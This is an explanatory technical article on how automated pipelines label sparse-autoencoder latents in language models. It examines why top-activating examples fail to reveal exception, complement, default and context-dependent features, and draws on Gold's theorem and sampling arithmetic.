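# Automated labeling of neural network features defined by absence, context or complement

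## What does it mean for a feature to be defined by where it stays silent?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal activity of a neural network represents. They now split a single large language model's activity into millions of small units, too many to interpret by hand, so they have a second language model write a short label for each one, mostly from a sample of the texts on which the unit responds most strongly. This method suits a unit that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is less clear that it suits a unit whose behavior depends on something being absent, such as one that responds to every member of a category except two, or one that stays on until something else switches it off.

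### Neurons, directions and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Most layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce a number called its activation.

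Neurons are hard to label one at a time because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Geometrically, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than it has axes.

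Researchers may have dismissed single neurons a little too quickly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as those of the learned units that replaced neurons in most recent work. The neuron's activations look less coherent when sampled across its whole range. Still, most labeling now deals with the learned units.

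They come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 items, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went up to 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Write $x$ for the vector of the model's activations at one token. The encoder gives unit $i$ the activation

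$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{enc} \cdot x + b_i^{enc}\right)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i^{dec}.$$

Here $w_i^{enc}$ is the direction that unit $i$ reads from, $w_i^{dec}$ is the direction it writes to, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. Training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty that grows with total activation. The penalty drives most units to zero on most inputs. In the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, on average, fewer than 300 units were active per token.

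Anthropic calls these units "features" in its papers. Many other researchers call them "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the network itself represents, whether a property of the input or of its own processing. The second usage is more helpful here because a latent is only meant to track a feature and may not match it.

The ReLU in the encoder matters more for silence than anything else in these equations. It returns its input when that input is positive and returns zero otherwise. The number that goes into it is the pre-activation, and a pre-activation of −0.1 and one of −50 both come out as zero. As Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out, this makes an input that actively inhibits a unit look the same as an input with no bearing on it. (Neurons are not always like this. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied,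 a neuron's activation can go well below zero, and they count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.)

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the transcoder, which has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its latents stand in for a step of computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares two versions. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and later ones.

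### Five kinds of firing rule

A latent fires when its activation is above zero. The rule for when this happens varies between latents, and five kinds are worth distinguishing.

A *presence feature* fires when a concept is present. The standard example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and it fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Even this feature has no sharp boundary, since it also fires weakly on similar bridges and other monuments.

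An *exception feature* fires on a category except for some of its members (A but not B). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles to illustrate feature absorption, a training fault in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, leaving the general one silent on those cases. As an invented example, suppose the general latent's pre-activation gets +4 from "U.S. city", −6 from "New York or Los Angeles" and a constant −1. On "Chicago" the total is 3, and the latent fires. On "New York" it is −3, and on a sourdough recipe it is −1. Negative totals are recorded as activations of 0, so "New York" and the recipe look the same in the record.

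Real latents have gaps like this. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for the small open model Gemma-2-2B and found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent dedicated to that word fires instead. The model can still spell "short", and a simple classifier trained on its activations detects the initial S there too. So the exception is part of the latent's firing rule, while the feature in the network may simply be "starts with S".

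A *complement feature* fires on everything except one concept B, without being limited to a broader category. An example would be a latent that is active on every token outside quotation marks. Something, such as a positive constant in the encoder, has to push the latent above zero on all those tokens. Because the training penalty increases with every activation, SAEs would probably learn few such latents, though this is inferred from the loss function rather than from a count.

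A *default feature* is on in a given setting unless another feature suppresses it. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active when the model is asked a question. Features for known people or known answers suppress them. The researchers found these "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A default feature could also look like an exception feature (active on questions, except those about familiar things), but calling it a "default" implies that a second feature causes the exception by suppressing it.

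Finally, a *context-dependent feature* fires on a concept only when the surrounding input meets a further condition. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out the simplest label, "typos", but the researchers learned this only because they tested for it. Further tests showed that the latent also fires on division by zero and on invalid input to functions, so "errors in code" describes it better than "typos in code".

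The boundaries between these kinds depend partly on wording. "Errors, but only in code" and "errors, except outside code" describe the same inputs. People tend to use whichever wording is shorter, and a labeling model presumably does too.

Silence alone also proves very little. With millions of latents and fewer than 300 active at a time, every latent is silent on almost every token. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is silent on the sourdough recipe, but that doesn't make it a detector of missing sourdough. Hesse and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. The bridge latent fails this test for sourdough, since adding the recipe to a text about the bridge should leave the activation roughly unchanged. For the city latent, a fair version of the test replaces "Chicago" with "New York"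 in the same sentence. The input still mentions a U.S. city, but now it is the excepted one, and the activation drops from 3 to zero. Starting from the recipe would show nothing because an activation of zero can't fall, so one would have to read the pre-activation instead.

### The word "not" and a rule that contains a "not"

A feature that detects negation is different from a feature with a negated firing rule, though the two are easy to confuse. Features that detect negation are common, and labelers name them without difficulty. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays latents with their automatic labels, lists one in the small model GPT-2 labeled "negations, particularly the word 'not.'" The tokens it most promotes include "necessarily", "exactly" and "entirely", which often follow "not". Another latent from the same SAE is labeled "phrases indicating a negation or exclusion". Both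 are ordinary presence features that track words like "not". Larger models seem to have more abstract versions. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues report latents in Gemma-2-27B that respond alike to the presence of "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-".

In the sentence "She lives in a big American city, but not in New York," a negation latent fires at "not". The city latent is silent at "New York", as it would be in "She lives in New York." It fires in "She lives in Chicago," which contains no negation, even though stating the rule for when it fires requires a "not".

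Research on how models process logical negation mostly concerns the word in the prompt, and what it has turned up is largely positive in content. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". For "not gas", the middle layers produced a representation that promotes "solid". Such promotion of fitting alternatives turned up in more than 80 percent of their examples, against more than 30 percent for direct suppression of the negated concept. Further on, they found a latent that promotes "metal" and "silver" in a prompt about things that are not gases. "Metals" would be a perfectly good label for it, and nothing about its firing rule need involve gases. (Their inspection of latents was small, about 20 examples, and it found readable ones for eight.)

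The two senses overlap in one case. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose support for "Madrid" weakens when the "not" appears. A latent that behaved this way would have a negated firing rule in which the excepted concept is negation itself. When "not" was added, the models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of the cases they had first got right, but how well a model handles the word doesn't indicate how many of its latents have exceptions.

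### Sensitivity and specificity

A label for a latent can be wrong in two ways. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that fit it. *Sensitivity* measures the "all" part and is the share of inputs fitting the label that make the latent fire. *Specificity* measures the "only" part and is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label. In medical statistics, specificity instead means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.

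Suppose a sample of text has 100 mentions of U.S. cities, 30 of them New York or Los Angeles, and the city latent fires on the other 70 and on nothing else. The label "U.S. cities" fits every firing, so its specificity is perfect. All of the label's error is in its sensitivity, which is 70 percent because the latent doesn't fire on New York or Los Angeles.

Many papers report the same two quantities as "precision" and "recall", but what one paper calls precision, another calls recall. Chanin and colleagues treat the latent as a classifier that detects a concept. Huang and colleagues instead treat the label as a classifier that predicts when the neuron fires, as do Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

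| Quantity | Latent as classifier (Chanin and colleagues) | Label as classifier (Huang and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues) | City latent labeled "U.S. cities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: P(latent fires, given that the input fits the label) | recall | precision | 70% |
| Specificity: P(input fits the label, given that the latent fires) | precision | recall | 100% |

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose automatic labels had scored well and reported a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. This means that the neurons fired on 64 percent of the texts that fit their labels, and that half of their firings were on texts that fit. A reader used to the other convention would mix up the two figures. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy neuron that fires on pictures of pets to show what each measure misses. The label "animal" gets a perfect recall in their sense, because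 every pet is an animal. Only their precision, at 0.5, shows that the label is too broad, in the same way that "U.S. cities" is too broad.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two quantities to measure, since it requires texts that fit the label but were not selected for activating the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid using the label. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new texts also activate the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored as highly interpretable on a standard automatic measure, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Filtering had already removed most latents from the pool, so the rate among all latents could well be different. The misses seem genuine, since human judges found 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate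 a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it.

Any such figure depends on which inputs are tested. New York and Los Angeles were common in the sample of 100 mentions, so the label "U.S. cities", which doesn't exclude them, lost 30 points of sensitivity. If the test instead used each of the 300 largest cities once, the same wrong label would score 298 out of 300.

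## How do automated pipelines label a feature?

In most labeling pipelines, one language model, the explainer, writes a label from a sample of texts, and another, the scorer, uses the label to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The pipelines differ in which texts each model receives. Whether a label for the city latent can mention New York, for example, depends first on whether the explainer receives a text about New York.

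### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline that several later ones build on in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran 10 million tokens from a training corpus through a language model and its SAE, in batches of 256 tokens, and recorded the activations. Fewer than 60 latents were active at a typical token. The pipeline tries to explain only these nonzero activations, not why a latent is inactive at other tokens.

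For each latent, Paulo and colleagues then picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, each with at least one token on which the latent fires. They tried three ways of picking them: taking only the strongest activations, drawing at random from all the snippets with a firing, and taking an equal number from each decile of activation strength. They expected the 32-token limit to give poor results for latents that respond to longer stretches of text, and left those for future work.

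The pipeline then puts delimiters around the tokens on which the latent fired and lists the strength of each firing after the snippet. In one demonstration, "over the moon" is marked in the middle of a sentence, with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 for its three tokens. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives this text with a prompt that includes the instruction "Simply describe the text features that are common in the examples." The prompt also calls for a short answer and allows the model to ignore uninformative examples, but it includes no instruction to consider what might be missing. For the city latent, the marked tokens would be "Chicago", "Houston", "Denver" and so on, and "U.S. cities" is the obvious reply.

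The last step is to score the label. The scorer receives the label and new snippets, without the activations, and predicts where the latent fires.

### Explain, simulate, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this division of labor at OpenAI, before SAEs were in wide use. It used GPT-4 both to label neurons in GPT-2 XL and to test the labels. As the explainer, GPT-4 read texts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a label. As the "simulator", it read only the label and a text, and predicted the activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

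The preference for top examples began with OpenAI's method. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers ran 50,000 texts through the model and used the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, because these gave the explainer more information than random texts did. Neurons fire rarely, so random texts contain few firings to predict when scoring an explanation. The researchers therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score on a mixture of the strongest texts and random ones. A more direct test replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's output changed, but it took a lot of compute, and the researchers mostly relied on the correlation.

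OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives results for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Huang and colleagues drew the 300 neurons for their audit from the high-scoring group. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised the label using the neuron's activations on them. Later work on silent inputs takes this idea further.

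Anthropic's researchers adapted the method for their 2023 dictionary of about 4,000 latents, and gave the explainer a much more varied sample. For each latent, Claude 2 received 49 snippets:

- 10 from the top of the latent's activation range
- 24 from lower down, two from each of 12 intervals
- 5 completely random ones
- 10 in which the latent's top tokens appeared in other contexts

Claude also received lists of the output tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses most. To test the label, it then predicted activations on 60 more snippets. Of these, 20 again had top tokens in other contexts and 10 were random.

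For a latent that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning, the snippets with top tokens in other contexts would contain "the" in other kinds of text. The latent presumably does not fire there, which might help the explainer identify the condition. These snippets would help less with the city latent, because its top tokens are names like "Chicago", which is a U.S. city in any context. "New York" would not be among the top tokens, since the latent never fires on it.

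The procedure for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 was simpler. An online summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, describes how the Anthropic team gave a model many examples that activate a latent and asked for their common characteristic. Claude Opus then rated, from 0 to 3, how closely other activating examples were related to the label. This can measure specificity, because it checks whether activating examples fit the label. But the scorer is never given text on which the latent was inactive, so the test can't measure sensitivity, and an overly broad label such as "U.S. cities" would get full marks.

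### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argued that most of this computation is unnecessary for SAE latents. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so whether it fires accounts for most of the variation in its activation, and a good label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. They proposed several scores that need less compute, and two of them have become common.

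In *detection*, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled snippets, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each snippet, answering 1 or 0. In *fuzzing*, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. In the version Neuronpedia describes, the activating snippets come from different levels of the activation range, and the non-activating ones have random tokens marked in the same proportion.

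Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 activating snippets, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Chance is 0.5 on both scores. Randomly assigned labels had a median of 0.51, and the pipeline's labels had medians of around 0.75.

Fuzzing and detection scores reveal different errors. The label for one latent in Gemma 2 9B described verbs that connect a subject with further details, typically in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognize a correctly marked verb. It scored 0.43 on detection because many sentences contain such verbs and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the latent.

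Detection and fuzzing also differ in how they treat a label that omits an exception. Suppose a sentence about New York is among the non-activating snippets for the city latent. In detection, a scorer given the label "U.S. cities" will wrongly answer 1, and the label loses a point. In fuzzing, the marks are on random tokens, so unless one of them lands on "New York", the scorer will correctly reject the marking and the label loses nothing.

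Detection and fuzzing cost far less than simulation. With Llama 70B as scorer and 100 snippets per latent, Paulo and colleagues put the cost for 100,000 latents at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the scorer can predict all tokens in one pass and $18,700 if it has to predict them one at a time. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 in calls to Llama 3.1, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. The cheaper scoring does not seem to reduce quality. The rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for an even cheaper score that compares numerical representations of the label and the snippets.

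### Benchmarks and public tools

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a variant of detection. GPT-4o-mini writes and tests labels for 1,000 latents per SAE, based on 2 million tokens of text split into 128-token sequences. The explainer receives the sequences with the highest activations, plus others drawn with probability proportional to their activation, so a sequence with zero activation is never drawn.

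The scorer then receives 14 sequences: ten random ones, two of the strongest, and two more from the weighted draw. Its accuracy is the score. If the latent fires on none of the random sequences, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, so the baseline is 71 percent, not 50 percent.

For a long time, Neuronpedia mainly used an adaptation of the OpenAI method, which works from the top activations. In June 2025 the site added another labeler, which *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes as more concise and better at recognizing latents that predict a particular next token. It became the default for latents in Neuronpedia's attribution graphs, diagrams of how latents influence one another as a model produces an answer.

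Recent research pipelines mostly keep the same structure. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free-form labels with a structured language, but scores its labels following Neuronpedia's version of detection and fuzzing, with 50 activating snippets spread over ten activation levels and 50 random ones. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Flash write labels from a random draw of activating snippets, and their detection test compared top-activating snippets with random ones. They studied the stability of the scores, which depended more on choices like the corpus and the draw than on the design of the SAE.

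### Labels based on what a latent does

All the evidence so far, apart from the token lists Anthropic used in 2023, comes from the inputs on which a latent fires. When a latent fires, it adds its decoder direction to the model's activations, which raises the scores (logits) of some possible next tokens and lowers those of others. An output-centric label describes these effects.

Lin's labeler combines both kinds of evidence by giving the explainer the top activating tokens, a separate list of the tokens that came immediately after them, and the output tokens that the latent promotes most. For one transcoder latent in Gemma-2-2B, the older labeler had produced a mixture of locations, political words and code. The most promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label was "cities". For another latent, the older method gave "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as explainer. The promoted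 tokens had nothing to do with a number, but the token after the top activating one was always "8", so the new labeler wrote "say 8". Lin notes that a labeler working from lists of tokens may miss subtle patterns that run over longer texts.

Some Neuronpedia pages show the explainer's reasoning, in which it looks for whatever the lists have in common. In one case, the model repeatedly considers fragments such as "wydd", "Cym" and "Gael", checks its idea against a rule about length, and favors "Celtic languages and culture". In another, the top texts cover medical research, a zip archive, a shooting event and a person's name. The explainer still looks for a "common thread" and suggests that the latent identifies tokens with a predictable continuation.

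Some latents may only make sense from the output side. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. To score labels for such latents, they generated text with and without an artificial change to the latent, and measured how much more likely the scorer found the label $z$ after reading the altered text:

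$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

A strong enough intervention makes any latent's effect obvious, so the comparison included only interventions that shifted the model's output probabilities by the same amount. On average, labels of this kind did slightly better on latents whose ordinary labels had scored badly on fuzzing.

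Output evidence doesn't identify a latent's exceptions, though. The decoder direction is the same every time the latent fires, and it doesn't record the inputs on which the latent stayed silent. The list of tokens that a latent suppresses shows which tokens become less likely when the latent is active, not what keeps the latent inactive.

### What each model receives

The table compares the inputs. "Silent texts" are texts on which the latent doesn't fire at any token.

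| Pipeline | Explainer receives | Silent texts for the explainer | Scorer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 20 strongest texts, with activations | None | Random texts, or a mixture of the strongest and random ones |
| Anthropic's 2023 dictionary | 10 top snippets, 24 from lower levels, 5 random, 10 with top tokens in other contexts; promoted and suppressed output tokens | Up to 15 | 6 top snippets, 24 from lower levels, 10 random, 20 with top tokens in other contexts |
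| Anthropic's labels for Claude 3 Sonnet | Activating examples | None | Other activating examples |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 activating snippets (strongest, random or by decile) | None | 100 activating snippets by decile, 100 non-activating |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Strongest sequences and an activation-weighted draw | None | 2 strongest, 2 weighted, 10 random |
| Lin's labeler on Neuronpedia | Top tokens, the tokens after them, promoted output tokens | None | With Neuronpedia's fuzzing: activating snippets by level, and non-activating ones with random marks |
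| van der Ben and colleagues | Random draw of activating snippets | None | For detection: top-activating and random snippets |

Most of these pipelines give silent texts to the scorer but not to the explainer, the model that writes the label. An exception could therefore lower a label's score, but the explainer has no silent texts from which to learn about it. The scorer's silent texts are also mostly random, and a random text is far more likely to be a recipe than a sentence about New York. Only the 2023 Anthropic pipeline deliberately gave either model silent texts that resemble the activating ones.

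### Why top examples became the default

Rarity is the most basic reason. Paulo and colleagues report that in an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30 percent of the latents fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15 percent never fired. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15 percent and 1 percent. To get about 250 latents per experiment that were active in a sample of 10,000 short snippets, van der Ben and colleagues had to start from 300 candidates for the small model Pythia-160M and 2,000 for Apertus-8B.

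If a latent fires in one snippet out of 10,000 and the explainer receives 40 random snippets, the chance that the latent fires in none of them is $0.9999^{40}$, or 99.6 percent. Those snippets would help little with labeling, because thousands of other latents also don't fire on them, so the pipeline has to select at least some snippets in which the latent fires.

How rarely a latent fires also affects scoring. When Anthropic's researchers weighted their test snippets to match the true frequency of firing, nearly all the weight went to random text. Predicting zero everywhere then did well, and labels that describe where a latent doesn't fire scored higher than labels that describe where it does. Those labels weren't necessarily informative about exceptions, since "does not fire on recipes" is true of almost every latent.

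The argument for showing the explainer the strongest snippets is that they make the pattern clearer. In the 2023 dictionary, the Anthropic researchers found that strong activations fit their interpretations better than weak ones did. This may be because a latent's direction is slightly off from the feature it should track, which would make weak activations partly noise. An explainer that tries to account for the noise can miss the pattern. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer's label scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing when it was based on top snippets. When the explainer saw snippets from across the whole range, it produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing.

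An individual strong activation also affects the model more than a weak one. The decoder multiplies a latent's direction by its activation, so an activation of 10 changes the model's internal state ten times as much as an activation of 1. A handful of top examples is often enough to suggest a label, which keeps the prompt short, and that matters when there are millions of latents to label. For someone searching a large dictionary for latents about food, for example, a concise label that is right about the strongest cases is probably more useful than a long one that tries to cover everything.

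On average, however, the evidence is against using top examples alone. Across more than 500 latents, Paulo and colleagues got better detection and fuzzing scores with random or decile sampling. Labels from top snippets were better at ruling out texts on which the latent is silent, but worse at recognizing its weaker firings. (They describe this as higher specificity and lower sensitivity, because they treat the label as a test for firing, in the medical sense. In the terms defined earlier it is roughly the reverse, since fewer of the latent's firings fit the label.)

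Readers of a label often can't tell how much of a latent's activity the top examples represent. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, criticizes naming latents after their top examples and displaying the rest in evenly spaced intervals of activation strength. Unlike deciles, these intervals can contain very different numbers of firings, and the post suggests printing each interval's share of firings next to it.

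Paulo and colleagues discuss a latent whose label improved with wider sampling. From its top snippets, the explainer labeled it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Snippets from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider sample could include Buffy because the latent fires weakly on the name. For the city latent, sampling from the whole range would add more of the cities on which it fires weakly, but the sample would still never include a text that mentions New York and no other city.

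## What can top-activating examples reveal about an exclusion?

Suppose an explainer receives 20 snippets on which the city latent fires, mentioning Chicago, Houston, Denver and other places. All of them fit both "U.S. cities" and "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". If Boston happens to be missing from the sample, they also fit "U.S. cities except Boston". A firing on "Boston" would rule out that last label. Examples of firing can show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. To show that "U.S. cities" is too broad, the explainer needs a case that fits the label but on which the latent does not fire, and here the only such cases are New York and Los Angeles.

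Tian and colleagues point out that no number of harmful requests that activate a latent can show that all harmful requests do. There is some evidence that automatic labels are too broad. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling a latent's examples. In preliminary trials, adding the latent's automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Based on the samples they inspected, they attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise.

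Snippets contain some negative evidence because they include tokens on which the latent doesn't fire. In a snippet about a flight from Chicago to New York, "Chicago" would have delimiters around it and "New York" would not. The unmarked "New York" is the counterexample the explainer needs, but it would be easy to overlook because nearly all the other tokens are also unmarked. A labeler like Lin's, which works only from a list of top tokens, wouldn't receive this counterexample.

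### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) formalized the problem of learning from positive examples. Gold was motivated partly by how children learn language, since they hear many correct sentences but rarely find out which strings of words are incorrect.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, describes the model. A language is a set of strings. The learner has a collection of candidate languages, one of which is the target, and receives strings from the target one at a time. The strings can come in any order, but every string in the target must appear at least once. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some finite point on, all its guesses are correct.

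By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify every language in a collection from positive examples alone if the collection contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. For any given learner, the proof constructs a sequence of strings on which that learner fails. The sequence presents strings from a small language until the learner guesses that language, then adds strings from a slightly larger one, and repeats. If the learner keeps revising its guess forever, the sequence covers the infinite language, and the learner never settles on it. If the learner stops revising, the sequence stays with the current language, which the learner has failed to recognize. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that a learner can identify this kind of collection if it also receives strings labeled as outside the language.

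*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) studies a collection that is closer to the problem of exceptions. It contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers except that one. The integers correspond to the members of a category, and the missing integer is the exception. No learner can identify this collection from positive examples either. Suppose the examples leave out 7 until the learner guesses "all except 7". If it never does, it has failed on that language. Then 7 appears, and the examples leave out a number that hasn't come up yet, say 50, until the learner guesses "all except 50", and so on. Each round also fills in the earliest number still missing, so every integer eventually appears. The correct answer is therefore "all integers", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely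 many times.

A learner could avoid this trap by always answering "all integers", but it would then be wrong about every set with an exception, and no positive example would correct it. A single labeled negative, such as "7 is not in the set", would rule out that answer. An explainer that always answers "U.S. cities" has much the same problem.

Charikar and colleagues let the learner make several guesses, only one of which has to be right. Two guesses are enough for the collection above: "all integers" and "all except the first integer, in some fixed order, that hasn't appeared". If the collection also includes sets with two exceptions, the learner needs three guesses, and so on. A labeling pipeline could likewise return several labels, but its users still wouldn't know which one was correct. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem in general. For any learner, there is some set in the collection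 and some distribution of examples for which the error rate doesn't fall to zero. Roughly, the learner can't tell an integer that never occurs from one that occurs extremely rarely.

The analogy with labeling is imperfect because the list of U.S. cities is finite, so the number of possible exceptions is finite too, and learners can identify any finite collection of languages from positive examples. A learner could always guess the smallest set consistent with the examples so far, and it would be right once every city that activates the latent had appeared. But a pipeline stops after 20 or 40 snippets. An explainer following the same rule would have to write a label like "Chicago, Houston, Denver and 17 other cities", which would never be too broad but would be of little use.

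The theorem also sets a stricter standard than labeling requires. Its learners must get the language exactly right for every possible order of examples, while a label only has to be good enough. Johnson thinks that for such reasons the theorem has little bearing on how children learn, and compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which causes calculators no trouble in practice. He also notes that, contrary to a common misreading, the theorem applies to all learners, including those with helpful biases and those that treat a string's long absence as evidence against it. A more capable explainer is therefore not guaranteed to make up for a lack of negative examples. It might still do well on ordinary text, depending on how often the excepted cases would normally appear.

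### How many examples would it take?

Let A be the category and B the exception, and let $p$ be the share of A that B makes up. If someone draws $k$ cases of A at random, whether or not the latent fires on them, the chance that none of them is a case of B is

$$(1-p)^k.$$

| Share of B in A | No B in 20 cases | No B in 40 cases | Cases needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9 |
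| 5% | 36% | 13% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 96% | 2,995 |

In the earlier sample of 100 mentions of U.S. cities, New York and Los Angeles made up 30 percent, so nine random mentions would probably include at least one of them. A set of 20 examples will usually miss an exception that makes up 1 percent of its category, even if the pipeline includes cases where the latent doesn't activate.

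Most pipelines show the explainer only texts on which the latent fires, so at best it can infer an exception from what those texts lack. Suppose B makes up 5 percent of A. If a latent fires on all of A, with no exception, a random sample of 20 firings will contain no B 36 percent of the time. Finding no B therefore multiplies the odds of "A except B" against "A" by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. If B makes up only 1 percent of A, the factor is 1.2.

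Many concepts could also be the missing one. Twenty snippets that each name one city leave out at least 280 of the 300 largest U.S. cities, and the explainer has no reason to pick out Tulsa rather than Fresno. The city latent is an unusually favorable case because its exceptions, New York and Los Angeles, are so prominent. If a latent fired on all U.S. cities, the chance that 20 random firings would include neither would be less than one in a thousand, so an attentive explainer could in principle find their absence odd.

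Adding random texts that don't activate the feature hardly helps. If B occurs in 1 of every 10,000 texts, a random set of 20 has about a 0.2 percent chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 texts. Near-miss negatives, which are non-activating texts chosen for their resemblance to the activating ones, would be much more informative.

### What ranking hides

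These calculations assume random examples, but many pipelines use the ones that activate the latent most strongly, which makes it even harder to infer anything from a missing example. "New York" would be missing from the top 20 whether the latent fired on it weakly or not at all. An explainer that wrote "except New York" because the name was missing might be wrong.

Ranking by activation also leaves out whatever lowers a latent's activation. In the invented city latent, "New York or Los Angeles" contributes −6 to the pre-activation. If it contributed −60, the top examples would be the same. Hesse and colleagues note that the inputs that activate a unit most contain the least of any concept that inhibits it. In a small network that they built by hand to detect motion, the inputs that activated the detector most did not reveal the kind of motion that suppresses it.

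If the pipeline also includes texts that don't activate the feature, sorting them by activation still can't separate suppressed texts from unrelated ones. The ReLU gives a suppressed text like "New York" and an unrelated one like a recipe the same activation of zero. Hesse and colleagues raise this problem for an earlier method that labels neurons across their full range of activation. In networks with a ReLU, that method uses the ReLU's output, so its "full range" doesn't include degrees of inhibition.

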